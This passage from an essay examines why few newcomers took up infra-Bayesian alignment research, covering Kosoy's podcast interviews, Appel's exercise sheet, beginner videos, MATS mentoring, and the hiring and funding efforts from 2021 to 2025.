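On this evidence, the original write-ups did drive capable people away, and for about five years the founders had no better introduction to offer them. It is much less clear that those people would otherwise have stayed to do research. By the spring of 2023, a reader could learn from Matolcsi in half an hour what the theory was for. Wentworth came away with what he called a decent intuitive idea of what it does and doesn't do, but still without the translation of its definitions and results that he had asked for. The view has been properly tested only since 2025, and some readers have probably missed the newer explanations. In September 2025, after the third part of Gelb's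 sequence had come out, the Alignment Forum's topic page for infra-Bayesianism still directed newcomers to the 2020 posts.

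## Interviews and recorded lectures as a way in

In March 2021, Daniel Filan interviewed Kosoy about the basic theory on his podcast, AXRP, which let people who had given up on the posts hear her explain it. This was a year before Demski advertised for someone to explain the theory better. Filan interviewed her again in April 2022 about infra-Bayesian physicalism, the founders' attempt to describe agents that are part of the physical world.

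An interviewer can stop an expert when a listener is about to get lost, and Filan often does. He asks Kosoy what she means by embedded agency and ergodic environments, and when she calls a probability distribution a linear functional, he explains the phrase himself. The first episode covers realizability, sets of distributions, Newcomb's problem and related problems, and plans for applying the theory to games and logic.

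An early question from Filan about counterfactual mugging leads to a good explanation of dynamic consistency, the idea Demski later forgot. In this problem, Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay can expect 1/2 × 1,000,000 − 1/2 × 100, or $499,950, while one that would refuse can expect nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs $100, so an agent that ignores the tails branch refuses. Kosoy returns to this case when she explains why an agent can't simply update every distribution in its set. Her explanation gives listeners the reason for the offset b without a formula, though she spends only a sentence on the offset itself.

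### Why not take an average?

Filan's most useful question was why the theory needs sets of distributions at all. He argued that a Bayesian could mix all the distributions in a convex set into one, and would then do well if the true distribution was in the set and badly if it wasn't, so he couldn't see what the set added.

Kosoy tells him to think of a set as a property the world might have, such as every even bit being 0. This example comes from the 2020 sequence. Averaging the set would force the agent to predict the odd bits as well, and they may be too complex for it to compute.

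Filan then checks that the agent would hold many such sets, for example one for "all even bits are 0" and another for the digits of pi. When he later asks how the agent's prior over these sets fits with worst-case planning, Kosoy describes two equivalent calculations. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a coin lands heads, and the agent has two equally likely hypotheses, one putting the probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.6 and 0.8. The agent can average the two worst cases, 0.2 and 0.6, to get 0.4. Or it can average every pair of distributions, one from each set, to get a single range from 0.4 to 0.6, then take the lowest value, which is also 0.4.

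Spoken explanations can contain slips. Kosoy begins her example with even bits that are 0, but when she defines the set, she makes the odd bits 0 and leaves the even bits open. One reader of the passage said they got lost at exactly that sentence, although they did not mention the switch. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), borrowed the example and edited it so that the odd bits are 0 throughout.

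The answer also had a gap. Kosoy had explained why a Bayesian might fail on the unpredictable bits, but not why that should stop it from learning the predictable ones. The gap came up later that month at a listening party on LessWrong, the larger discussion site that carries the Alignment Forum's posts. The event, *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2021), set aside half an hour for the podcast and an hour and a half for discussion. (The episode runs for over an hour, so one person recommended playing it at double speed.)

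One participant argued that a Solomonoff prior, which covers all computable hypotheses and favours those with short programs, should be able to learn the pattern in the example. A program that writes 0 on every even bit and copies the odd bits from a stored list is shorter than one that stores the entire sequence. Filan replied that he had not understood the theory's account of learning when he recorded the interview and "was too afraid to ask". After more discussion, the participant found a flaw in their own argument. The stored list is finite, and a program that switches the even bits to 1 when the list runs out is hardly longer than one that keeps them at 0, so the prior barely favours the right program. Another reply suggested that a Solomonoff prior could probably learn this particular pattern but not more general ones, in which case the podcast's main example may not be the best one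 to use.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Filan again asked what an agent would lose by averaging. This time Kosoy supplied the missing step, which is that bits the prior fails to capture can prevent the agent from learning the bits it could have predicted.

Suppose every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is 1. A Bayesian considers two hypotheses that treat the bits as independent. Under the first, even bits are certainly 0 and odd bits are fair coin flips. Under the second, even bits are 0 with probability 0.6 and odd bits are 1 with probability 0.9. Each pair of bits has probability 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 under the second. After 100 pairs, the evidence favours the second hypothesis by about 2,200 to 1. The Bayesian then gives the next even bit only about a 60% chance of being 0, although the first hypothesis was right about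 the even bits. An infra-Bayesian can keep the correct claim about the even bits without guessing about the odd bits.

In 2022, Filan gave the example of an agent that expects half of the odd bits to be 1 when the true share is a third. This error causes the problem when the agent's hypotheses disagree about both the odd and the even bits. If every hypothesis made the same mistake about the odd bits, independently of the even ones, the mistake would cancel out and the agent would learn the even bits normally. Kosoy's general point is still correct, but listeners would have had to work out this distinction themselves.

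### Where the second interview becomes hard

Before the second recording, Filan asked people what they wanted to hear. He told Kosoy that many had put off reading the posts because they looked mathematical and the benefit was unclear. She answered by going through the problems in AI where realizability fails.

The next part is still suitable for beginners. Kosoy describes an AI that sees through a camera until someone throws a towel over it and every pixel goes black. The laws of physics haven't changed, but an AI whose hypotheses describe only its own inputs can take seriously the idea that they change whenever all its pixels are black. That idea is short to state in terms of pixels, so a preference for simple hypotheses does little to rule it out. Physicalism is meant to solve this by having the agent describe the universe from outside and then locate itself within it.

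The interview gets much harder to follow by ear when Filan asks what these descriptions consist of. Kosoy answers that each is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of all computer programs. She calls this belief an ultradistribution, a variant of an infradistribution that uses losses instead of rewards, and then narrows it to homogeneous ultradistributions, whose members are measures that may add up to less than 1. A few minutes later, the interview reaches the bridge transform, which turns a belief over Φ × Γ into one over Φ × 2^Γ × Γ. Here Φ is the set of possible physical histories, Γ is the set of ways the programs' outputs could turn out, and 2^Γ is the set of all subsets of Γ.

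Filan's attempts to restate the idea help. The idea is that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. When Filan asks whether he has understood how the agent finds itself, Kosoy gives an example in which the agent's program receives the sight of a red room as input and outputs which hand to raise. If a hypothesis describes a universe that would look different depending on the hand, then that universe runs the agent with a red room in view, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. Otherwise, the hypothesis makes no such prediction.

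Some of the later difficulty comes from the theory itself rather than the way it is explained. Under the monotonicity principle, an agent can never prefer that a program not run. Filan gives the example of two programs, one a happy person and the other a person who wishes they did not exist. The agent cannot want the first to run and the second not to. Kosoy explains that the agent can never rule out that a program is running somewhere at a finer level of physical detail, so under worst-case planning it must assume that any unwanted program is running. She calls the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework, so a listener who finds it hard to accept has probably understood it.

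### What listeners learned

Rohin Shah gave the strongest testimony for the first episode, writing that it finally let him understand the sequence well enough to summarise it for his newsletter. Hypotheses A and B in the earlier worked example come from that summary, which builds up the update rule in the same order. The interview is less detailed than the summary, so he must have relied on the posts too. He was also an alignment researcher who had already tried to read them. Even after the interview, he said he did not yet understand the theory very well, and he questioned its use of worst-case reasoning.

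A commenter under Abram Demski's advertisement thought the episode was the first thing on the subject they had not given up on. They had meant to read the transcript and distil it further, but had not done so a year after the recording.

Byrnes had found some of Kosoy's views hard to follow, partly because of how she explained them, and he recommended the episode alongside Shimi's explainer. His own post resembles a written interview, because he prints her replies next to his paraphrases. He compares hypotheses that leave things open to the law of conservation of energy, which nobody faults for failing to predict the half-life of tritium. Understanding the idea did not make him want to work on it, however. He preferred an approach based on prediction markets, in which each trader bets only on what they know, because he thought it was closer to how the brain learns. Kosoy replied that this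 approach covers forecasting, while infra-Bayesianism also covers action.

Listeners who knew less mathematics had more trouble. One, who had studied humanities, followed the first 20 minutes well but paused at 28:19 to look up convex sets and cones, and needed linear algebra to understand the explanations online. No earlier AXRP episode had made them stop to study. Filan explained both terms in a reply. He said he hadn't asked Kosoy to define them because he thought listeners could follow without the definitions, but conceded that he could have told listeners this during the episode.

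The comments from the listening party best show what an attentive audience still missed. One participant said that the example with the bits had helped a lot, but still did not see why the sets were convex or why beliefs should include a term for branches that did not happen. Another understood the theory only superficially, and entirely in terms of the malevolent deity Murphy. Someone asked whether a bookmaker could exploit an infra-Bayesian agent. The reply was that an agent with random bits that its environment cannot predict plays an equilibrium strategy in a game against Murphy. That strategy is also a best response for some ordinary Bayesian, so the usual arguments that only non-Bayesians are exploitable do not apply.

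Another participant was confused by g, the payoff on the branch that did not occur. The answer was that setting g to the agent's real payoffs keeps the agent consistent with its earlier plans, while setting g to 1 everywhere comes closest to an ordinary update. Kirchner's explainer got this backwards more than a year later, although the correct explanation was already in the comments of the event, which had ended.

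### Later interviews and lectures

Will Petillo's video interview with Kosoy, which was online by May 2024, is for a broader audience. He describes it as a relatively beginner-friendly account of the goals of the learning-theoretic agenda and of why safe AI needs more theory. He also made short highlight clips from it. Kosoy distinguishes machine learning in general, which has a well-developed mathematical theory, from deep learning, whose success nobody can yet explain mathematically. She mentions infra-Bayesianism as one of the things missing from classical theories of agents. The interview gives newcomers a reason to care about the agenda, but it doesn't replace the first AXRP episode as an introduction to infra-Bayesianism.

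On 27 October 2024, Kosoy announced a set of video lectures on the agenda, available on YouTube. They require more commitment than a podcast. On LessWrong's topic page for infra-Bayesianism, the announcement has 78 points, over twice as many as the first AXRP episode, but no comments, so it is hard to tell what viewers learned. The page has entries up to December 2025, but lists no interviews or recorded talks after this announcement. The main new introduction of 2025 was Gelb's written sequence.

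Nobody seems to have named an interview as the start of their own research on infra-Bayesianism. This is weak evidence, because people seldom record what first drew them to a subject. Still, the listeners who left the clearest accounts, Shah and Byrnes, already had their own research and continued with it. Kosoy told Petillo that her route into the field began with papers on general AI by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter. She then read LessWrong and developed her own ideas in her free time, and MIRI began paying her only later.

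The time it takes to learn infra-Bayesianism also suggests a limit to what an interview can do. Parker and Garrod report in *Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2022), their video series for beginners, that they spent about 400 hours in total learning the theory before starting the videos. Listening to Kosoy and Filan for an hour can help someone decide whether to put in that kind of time.

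## The view that newcomers learn by working problems

Alexander Appel, the founder who posts as Diffractor, came to think that reading alone would never be enough. People kept saying that infra-Bayesianism seemed interesting but was a lot to get through. In *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022) replied that the existing posts were probably not the best route for anyone who wanted to prove new things with the theory or use it casually on other problems. Appel's alternative was a sheet of exercises that lead learners to invent most of the basic theory themselves.

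Abram Demski had trouble using the ideas in his own work even after studying them carefully, which fits this argument well. Someone who has read a proof knows the theorem is true, but may not know which of its assumptions matter until they try to prove it without one of them.

Appel had made the same case in a comment under the 2020 introduction, writing that working through problems gives better feedback and retention than "slogging through the old posts". He also acknowledged that exercises are short on motivation and philosophy. Like a functional analysis textbook, his problems were for readers who already wanted to learn the subject. They could help those readers, but not the commenter who gave up because it wasn't clear that the theory was worth the time.

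### One problem from the first sheet

The sheet came out on 1 September 2022. Appel modelled it on a set of exercises about fixed points by Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher. It builds up to the Fundamental Theorem of Inframeasures, which is the duality theorem from the 2020 sequence, linking sets of pairs (λμ, b) to rules for valuing payoff functions. (An inframeasure is an infradistribution before the final rescaling.)

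In an early problem, the reader proves a version of the theorem for functions of one number. A function is affine if its graph is a straight line, and concave if the straight segment between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The infimum of a collection of numbers is the largest number that none of them falls below. Unlike a minimum, it doesn't have to be in the collection.

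Let f be a continuous concave function on an interval. The claim is that f(x) is the infimum of l(x) over all affine functions l that lie on or above f. Each such l satisfies l(x) ≥ f(x), so the infimum is at least f(x). It remains to find, for any ε > 0, an affine function that lies on or above f and whose value at x is within ε of f(x).

The region on or below the graph is convex because f is concave, and it contains its boundary because f is continuous. Let v be the point at height f(x) + ε directly above the graph at x. Since v lies outside the region, some straight line has v on one side and the whole region on the other. The proof of this separation fact is a bonus on the sheet. The line cannot be vertical, because v is directly above a point of the region and no vertical line can separate two such points. So the line is the graph of an affine function l. The region lies below the line,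 so l is at least f everywhere, and v lies above it, so l(x) is less than f(x) + ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the infimum is f(x).

The word "infimum" matters here because a minimum may not exist. Let f be the square root function on the interval from 0 to 1. Its tangent at a point a > 0 has height √a/2 at x = 0, which can be arbitrarily close to 0 but never equals it. A line that did reach 0 there would have the form mx, and to stay at or above √x it would need a slope m of at least 1/√x for every x > 0 in the interval, which is impossible because 1/√x grows without bound as x approaches 0. Fudenberg and Levine (2023) point out that several published analyses in economics claim or imply that a continuous concave function is always a minimum of affine functions, and they give their own counterexample. If economists can make this mistake in print, a newcomer who has only read the theorem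 probably doesn't know it as well as they think.

### From straight lines to the worst case

A small bet connects the problem to infra-Bayesianism. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability p between 1/4 and 3/4. It has one dollar to divide, and gets back whatever it put on the side that comes up. If it puts x on heads and 1 − x on tails, its expected payoff is

px + (1 − p)(1 − x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)x.

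For each p this is a straight line in x. The maximin score of a division is the value of the lowest line at that x. The lowest line is 1/4 + x/2 (from p = 3/4) when x is below 1/2, and 3/4 − x/2 (from p = 1/4) when x is above 1/2. The score is therefore highest at x = 1/2, so the agent splits the dollar evenly and is certain of 50 cents.

Conversely, someone who knows only the tent, meaning how much the agent values each division, can work out what the agent believes. The lines that stay on or above the tent and touch its peak have slopes between −1/2 and 1/2. Each slope equals 2p − 1, so p runs from 1/4 to 3/4, which is the original credal set. Other lines, such as the constant 1, lie above the tent, but they are never the lowest, so including them does not change the tent.

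The later problems replace the number x with a payoff function. Learners impose conditions on how an agent values payoffs and work out what each condition implies about the affine functions above.

| Condition on the agent's valuations | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Continuous, and concave: a mixture of two payoff functions is worth at least the same mixture of their values | The value is an infimum of affine functions |
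| Monotone: raising payoffs never lowers the value | The weights in each λμ are never negative |
| A payoff of 0 everywhere is worth at least 0 | Each b is at least 0 |
| Changing every payoff by at most d changes the value by at most d | Each λ is at most 1 |

Together, these results show that the value of a payoff function f is the infimum of λμ(f) + b over a set of pairs. This is the formula for valuing an infradistribution, and the learner has derived it from conditions that do not refer to a worst case. One reader who posted answers under *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* ended with "Oh hey, worst case selection! That's neat."

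The exercises introduce maximin better than most explainers did. Readers of those explainers learned at the start that the agent plans for the worst case, and several concluded that it must be paranoid. Someone who has done the exercises knows that the pessimism comes from concavity, which is a preference for hedging. If the condition is reversed, so that a mixture is worth at most the mixture of the values, the same proof with its inequalities reversed gives a supremum, and the agent plans for the best case. So the theorem doesn't show that an agent ought to be pessimistic, but it does identify the assumption a sceptic could dispute.

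### What readers did with the sheet

People posted mathematics under the exercises, while comments under the explainers mostly show whether readers felt they had understood. The reader who noticed the worst-case selection wrote out most of the first six problems and the bonus. Someone else put complete solutions on a blog and asked others to "nitpick them to death". Another commenter found a shorter proof that an infimum inherits the four conditions from the functions it is taken over, then raised a small research question of their own by asking whether there was a succinct description of all the properties for which the proof would work.

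Working alone has its risks, though. One commenter advised Appel to direct beginners to a guide on writing proofs, because otherwise they might get hopelessly stuck or "think they've proven something when they really haven't". Something close to that happened in the posted answers. The reader ruled out a vertical separating line on the grounds that it would require a discontinuous function. The conclusion is right, but the correct reason is that the graph has a point directly beneath v. A study partner would probably have caught this mistake. The same reader wrote out only part of the fourth problem, where the argument moves from functions of a number to functions of payoff functions, because they expected to learn little more from it.

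Another reader asked whether there was a list of open and tractable problems in the theory, a question Appel would have hoped to hear from someone who had worked through the exercises. But the first sheet alone does not lead to research. Appel conceded that it was some distance from much of the later work and said that further sheets were on the way. It covers inframeasures but not policies, regret or learning, and Kosoy had said in March 2022 that she did not yet know how general inframeasures needed to be. A newcomer who mastered the sheet in 2022 had therefore practised some of the theory's hardest mathematics, but perhaps not the part most useful for finding new results.

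### The summer fellowship and the 400 hours

Before Appel published his exercises, Jack Parker and Connall Garrod worked on them under his mentorship in the summer of 2022, as part of a research fellowship run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). They and Thomas Larsen, who published his own explainer that year, added proof sketches, definitions and commentary, which Appel thought made the exercises dramatically better. Several other people tested the problems and supplied solutions, most prominently Viktoria Malyasova.

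Parker and Garrod then released their video series for beginners on 22 September 2022. They wanted to make the resource they would have liked when they started, one that viewers could follow without pausing to look up a word. They chose video mainly because few people were using it to teach alignment. The first four videos cover preliminaries that a prepared viewer can skip, and Kosoy checked parts five to eight for accuracy. The series also explains Pre-DCA, a proposal by Kosoy for aligning an AI, to show what the theory might be used for. Parker and Garrod warned that she was changing the proposal so fast that parts of the video would soon be out of date. Gelb, whose own sequence came three years later, is among those they thank for helping.

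Someone who planned to do the exercises asked whether the videos would spoil them. The pair who replied said they wouldn't, and that it was better to watch the videos first, because the problems can feel like a big, abstract set disconnected from the subject without some idea of how the theory might help with alignment. The pair had probably spent more time on the exercises than anyone except Appel, and they evidently believed in practice, but they thought it should come after an explanation.

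Their account also contains the best available figure for how long it takes to learn infra-Bayesianism. Before starting the videos, they spent about 400 hours between them trying to understand the theory, mainly by working through the original exercises together and then polishing them. If they shared the work equally, that is 200 hours each, or five full-time weeks. Writing, filming and editing took another 320 hours, which brings the total to nine full-time weeks each.

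The 400 hours could be too high or too low an estimate for another newcomer. Parker and Garrod spent some of that time improving the sheet for other people, so the learning alone took less. But they had each other to argue with and one of the theory's founders as their mentor, so a person working alone should expect to be slower. They also had a limited goal. By the end they could explain the theory to beginners, which is some way short of proving something new about it. They judged that only people with a graduate-level understanding of mathematics could follow the original posts, and that even those people would benefit from starting with a gentle overview.

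Two hundred hours is not excessive for a mathematical subject, since a graduate student might spend roughly that long on one or two demanding courses. But the student also gets problem sets in a sensible order, someone to mark them, and classmates who are stuck on the same question, while a newcomer to infra-Bayesianism in 2022 could get only one problem sheet and some videos.

### The living textbook and the missing sheets

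Appel described the exercises as the exercise section of a planned "living textbook", which was to start from scratch and bring readers quickly to the frontier of the research. He said they contained all the mathematics a learner would need to reinvent a good chunk of the theory. Kosoy also mentioned the textbook when readers asked her for something easier.

One of those readers was not reassured and wanted an explanation, basically without mathematics and suitable for a five-year-old, of why the theory matters. The reader had heard enough people try to learn it to worry that Kosoy and Appel "keep overshooting in complexity", and wondered whether Appel was trying out his explanations on people with different backgrounds to see what they understood. This was a good question, because a founder can't easily tell where a beginner will get stuck, and the surest way to find out is to watch beginners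 try.

In the comment where he recommended the exercises, Appel said that he had not calibrated their difficulty. He had received little useful feedback, because giving it required working through all of them. He also had to keep sending people private links to the problems. He would have liked to make them public, but if they were as important as he thought, he preferred to release them one at a time and have a group work through each, as people had done with the fixed-point exercises. That plan would have given him many testers at once, but it needed a group willing to do difficult mathematics on a schedule, for a theory that few of them could yet judge.

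When Diffractor and Vanessa introduced the theory in 2020, they announced a group readthrough of the sequence on MIRIxDiscord, a chat server. They planned to answer questions there and hoped to find collaborators. There seems to be no public record of how many people came or how far they got. The 2021 listening party was for discussing the theory rather than solving problems.

When Appel released the first sheet, he wrote that he might release more, depending on the feedback, and that he would publish the unpolished versions if nobody made polished ones. So far, neither a second sheet nor the textbook seems to be public. The September 2023 summary with simple problems, written by someone else, is the closest thing to further exercises. A later comment under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, an overview of Kosoy's programme, recommends her video lectures, rather than exercises,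 as a companion for learners.

People kept using the first sheet, and someone linked to it in a comment as recently as April 2026. It led some readers to write proofs, and Parker and Garrod learned the theory from it. But no other sheet appeared, so the practice view has been tested less thoroughly than the view about explanations, which got a complete introduction in 2025. Nobody knows what a full course of problems, ending near an open question, would do. Anyone who writes out six functional analysis problems by choice was already a promising recruit, so it is also hard to separate the effect of the exercises from the kind of person who attempts them.

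### A general programme that ran into the same work

Kabir Kumar, who runs the group AI Plans, organised a five-week research programme in 2025 that shows how hard it is for outsiders to produce study materials. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* (Kumar, 2025) reports that 298 people signed up, about half of them with PhDs, but about 15 took part.

Infra-Bayesianism was not one of the programme's tracks. The call for applicants, *Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 Weeks*, and *Announcing the Moonshot Alignment Program* both list the theory of agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason), applied agent foundations, alignment based on neuroscience, better methods for training AI systems on preferences, and a fifth track open to original ideas. A participant could have chosen infra-Bayesianism within agent foundations, and an early draft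 of the event page gave it as an example of existing theory that a team might implement. But the senior mentors were Demski, there for his work on whether agents can trust their successors, and Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent. Kosoy helped Kumar prepare the programme but did not mentor in it.

Kumar blamed his own organisation for most of the fall from 298 people to 15, so the fall does not measure how many newcomers infra-Bayesianism loses. He had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and then found that nobody else on the team could write it. Custom software for reviewing applications took up several more days of his time, and the programme started two weeks late. The applicants had applied to a programme on alignment in general, so their number is not evidence of demand for infra-Bayesianism either.

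Kumar had expected a high-level study guide to each track to be fairly easy to write, but it was "much, much, much harder" than he thought, even for teammates with stronger technical backgrounds. They had a great deal to read, and had to learn more mathematics before they could understand it. The delay to the guides also delayed the programme. Next time he plans to start with a plain reading list, and he names the first sheet of Infra-Exercises as one item.

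Parker and Garrod turned rough problems into a usable sheet, but they had hundreds of hours to work on it and could ask Appel questions. Kumar's volunteers had neither advantage, and they had several fields to cover. If these cases are typical, people who do not already know infra-Bayesianism cannot write the missing sheets quickly, and the few who do know it have their own research to do.

Even with good guides, the participants would have had little time for the theory. The programme's minimum was ten hours a week, or 50 hours over five weeks, a quarter of what Parker and Garrod each spent on learning. While Kumar was preparing, Kosoy told him that five weeks was short. In her experience, newcomers usually need at least two weeks to understand a problem, and she put the minimum for making progress at about four months.

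## The view that mentors, money and paid posts were the limit

Few people can afford four months of unpaid full-time work, and a research career lasts much longer. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* told mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists that the agenda has many "shovel-ready" research directions that people can advance in parallel, and that it needs more researchers. She thinks the agenda is the last good chance to solve the technical side of AI alignment, and that even successful regulation would only give researchers more time for this work.

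The topics Kosoy offered look separable. One would extend the bridge transform, which made her second AXRP interview so hard to follow, to infinite settings. Another concerns the learnability of rules for making decisions with credal sets. Someone could make progress on either without waiting for the other. But a newcomer also needs someone to explain the problem, notice when a promising definition is the wrong one and check the proofs. For most of these topics that person is Kosoy, because the ideas are largely hers and nobody has written them out in full. Newcomers working on different problems would therefore still be waiting for the same mentor.

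### How a stream works

Kosoy's streams at MATS begin with a mathematics test. *Agent Foundations*, MATS's page on her stream, asks for people who have proved difficult original theorems, can make a vague idea rigorous, and can find and learn whatever background they lack. Applicants should already know theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis. One person who looked at the problems for the winter 2023 stream thought they could put together tedious proofs for two, but had no method for a third.

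Those who are accepted work on a project within the agenda and meet Kosoy as a group by video for an hour a week. They can also write to her on Slack, where she usually replies within a day or two, and she gives detailed feedback on drafts. A typical project ends with an Alignment Forum post that explains one of the agenda's existing ideas more fully or more rigorously than anyone has before. The post may also prove some basic results that later work will need.

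*Infra-Bayesian Logic* is a post of this kind. In a thread of short notes, Kosoy had outlined how infra-Bayesian beliefs could give meanings to the sentences of a formal logic. MATS participants added details and examples, then tried to repair some known faults. One fault was that certain maps in the construction are not continuous, so a tiny change in the input can cause a jump in the output.

An example shows how logic and credal sets could clash in this way. Suppose that "and" means keeping only the distributions in both of two sets. The first set contains every distribution that gives heads a probability of at most 1/2, and the second every distribution that gives heads at least 1/2 + ε. If ε is 0, the sets share exactly one distribution, the fair coin. If ε is even slightly above 0, they share none, and the combined statement becomes a contradiction. The participants tried several mathematical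 settings to remove the faults in Kosoy's construction and reported that none worked.

A published failure like this is useful, since the next person can skip those repairs. The work was also good training, because the participants had to make a loose idea precise, a skill listed on the selection page. But Kosoy had supplied the question and read the drafts, so the post doesn't show whether the participants could have found a good question without her.

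### The cohorts

Kosoy mentored at least two MATS cohorts before 2025. Neither she nor MATS seems to have published the number of participants in her stream.

| Cohort | Participants under Kosoy | Known projects |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2022 | Unpublished | Three public write-ups by late 2023, and one project that Kosoy thought more impressive but that was still unpublished |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | Unpublished; the whole programme had 63 | At least two posts, on the running time of "string machines" and on "infra-Bayesian haggling" |

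In her 2025 advertisement, Kosoy linked to five projects by her MATS scholars as examples, and five is the best available estimate of the minimum number they finished.

Across the whole winter 2023–24 programme, MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants for its main research phase and had 23 mentors, so the average mentor had fewer than three scholars. Individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. MATS named both money and mentor time as bottlenecks. It could not afford as many scholars as the mentors wanted, so its staff allocated places where they thought one more scholar would be most valuable.

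More money would not have removed the other bottleneck, which was mentors' time. When MATS surveyed its mentors, 95% said that time spent on an additional scholar would come at the expense of their own projects. The loss is probably greater for Kosoy than for most mentors, because she is the theory's main source of new ideas and correcting beginners' drafts leaves her less time to work on them.

### A salary without much guidance

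In 2022, Kosoy tried to hire someone who would not need a mentor. ALTER's *[Closed] Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* came out in April, four weeks after Demski's advertisement for an explainer. ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, is an Israeli charity with Kosoy on its board. It had a grant from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, and offered $60,000 to $180,000 a year for full-time remote work.

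The researcher could choose from ten open problems, four of which mentioned infra-Bayesianism, or propose another that Kosoy considered important enough. Applicants had to have already proved original theorems, and ALTER expected results "with minimal or no guidance". Someone with a bachelor's degree in mathematics who asked whether to apply was told that the post was for people who could already contribute at a very high level, and was offered a separate discussion about support for learning.

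Another reader asked whom Kosoy would choose if she could have anyone. She suggested Maria-Florina Balcan or Constantinos Daskalakis, both leading theoretical computer scientists. A third reader pointed out that professors like these probably earned more than the top of the range, and had tenure and excellent graduate students. ALTER could more realistically hope for someone earlier in their career, who would be less likely to manage without guidance.

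Kosoy had also not searched very widely. She posted the advertisement on the Effective Altruism Forum too, where a commenter suggested a job site run by the American Mathematical Society. Kosoy replied that she planned to search more widely later, but did not understand the academic job market and did not want to spend a lot of time studying it just then. The commenter later found that employers had to pay several hundred dollars to register on the site, which was little compared with the salary.

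ALTER hired the mathematician Vadim Weinstein. FTX then collapsed in November 2022, and by January 2023 ALTER was trying to replace the grant that paid him. Its bank had also barred it from receiving money from international organisations, so it could not collect other grants it had already won. In June, ALTER (2023) wrote that its first hire for the agenda had been "not as successful as hoped", but did not say what had gone wrong. It said that in future Kosoy would interact more with researchers, give them more guidance, and hire people only once she understood their concrete plans.

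This is the best evidence that salaries alone were not enough. ALTER had found a mathematician for a demanding post, and came to think that the next one would need more of Kosoy's time. The evidence is weaker because the post's funder went bankrupt within months, which could have disrupted anybody's research. ALTER also wanted a research manager, who might have taken over some of Kosoy's supervision. It called the position critical but had no money for it, so to that extent a lack of funds also limited mentoring.

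A second attempt to find people who could work alone did worse. In September 2022, ALTER announced a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the agenda over the following year. Kosoy wrote that she was running it mainly to hire the winners. An entry had to contain a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with good properties. Four judges would each mark the finalists out of 4, and the winner needed a total of at least 12. Kosoy offered comments on well-written proposals but did not promise mentoring. There was one entry, and it did not merit the prize.

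The terms would have put off many people who were capable of the work, so one entry in a year doesn't show that almost nobody was. A mathematician would have had to spend months learning the theory and more months proving something hard, all unpaid, for a chance at a sum below the lowest salary in the April advertisement. Someone with a university post can take that risk more easily but has less reason to. The result is mainly evidence against the hope of finding researchers who need neither a mentor nor money in advance.

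### The 2025 programme

By February 2025, Kosoy was planning a different kind of opening, a summer of close supervision for a few people. The typical applicant would be a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher in mathematics or computer science. She did not require credentials, but applicants had to have proved non-trivial original theorems and be at least considering a long-term career in alignment research. She also hoped they would have a publication, a preprint or something comparable.

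Applicants would fill in a form, and in early April Kosoy would send them several mathematics problems. Applications would close on 1 May, and she expected to accept two to four people. The programme would run from about 31 May to 31 August, mostly online. Participants would receive a stipend, weekly video calls with Kosoy and written help between calls. In June there would be a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe, with travel and lodging paid for. Participants would study the agenda's reading list and Kosoy's video lectures, then choose a project and work on it alone or in a group. The best participants would be strong candidates for further grants or positions, which Kosoy would try to create.

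The first commenter wanted to see the list of projects before deciding whether to apply, because applying would take a good deal of time. Kosoy added nine examples. She later wrote that interest had been "modest", and asked people who had decided not to apply why. One person answered that they had put off deciding until after a course on learning theory, which they had vaguely assumed was connected to the programme.

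Kosoy then cancelled that year's programme for lack of funding, according to a note at the top of the post. The note gives the PIBBSS fellowship as an alternative for people who want her mentorship.

The missing sum was probably small. Kosoy never published a budget, but PIBBSS later paid its fellows $4,000 a month. At that rate, stipends for four people over three months would have cost $48,000. The workshop would have added to that, but a summer of mentoring for four people would still have cost little compared with most of the salaries that ALTER had advertised for one researcher. Kosoy doesn't say which funders she approached or how much she asked for, so it is unclear whether they turned the programme down or she ran out of time to raise the money.

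The modest interest is harder to interpret. Kosoy announced the programme while she was still working out its funding and logistics, so applicants had to prepare for a mathematics test without knowing whether there would be any places. A doctoral student might do that for a free summer, but a postdoctoral researcher looking for the next job has less time to risk. Applicants also didn't know what would follow the programme. The advertisement appeared on LessWrong, so it reached the small share of mathematicians who already read a site about AI risk.

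Still, the response to Kosoy's call for researchers doesn't fit the idea that many qualified people were held back only by a lack of money. By the end of 2023, ALTER had collected the names of well over 100 people interested in mathematical AI alignment (ALTER, 2023). That list covered the whole field, and people didn't have to prove a theorem to join it. A year later, Kosoy asked for people with a record of original research and found the response disappointing. Far fewer people seem to meet her standard already than are interested in the field. But she needed only two to four people, and she never said she had too few to fill those places.

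Even a fully funded programme would have trained people slowly. If Kosoy had run it every summer from 2022 to 2026 with two to four places, between 10 and 20 people would have completed a first project. She planned to do most of the mentoring herself, though she thought some other people might help. The obvious way to train more people is for former participants to become mentors, but some of them would have to stay in the field long enough, and that requires paid posts.

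The programme was also shorter than she might have liked. It lasted three months, and she later told Kumar that making progress on a research problem takes at least four. Writing up an existing idea is a smaller task, so three months may be enough for a good first project, but a participant who wanted to go further would need the grant or position that did not yet exist.

### Who paid for the work

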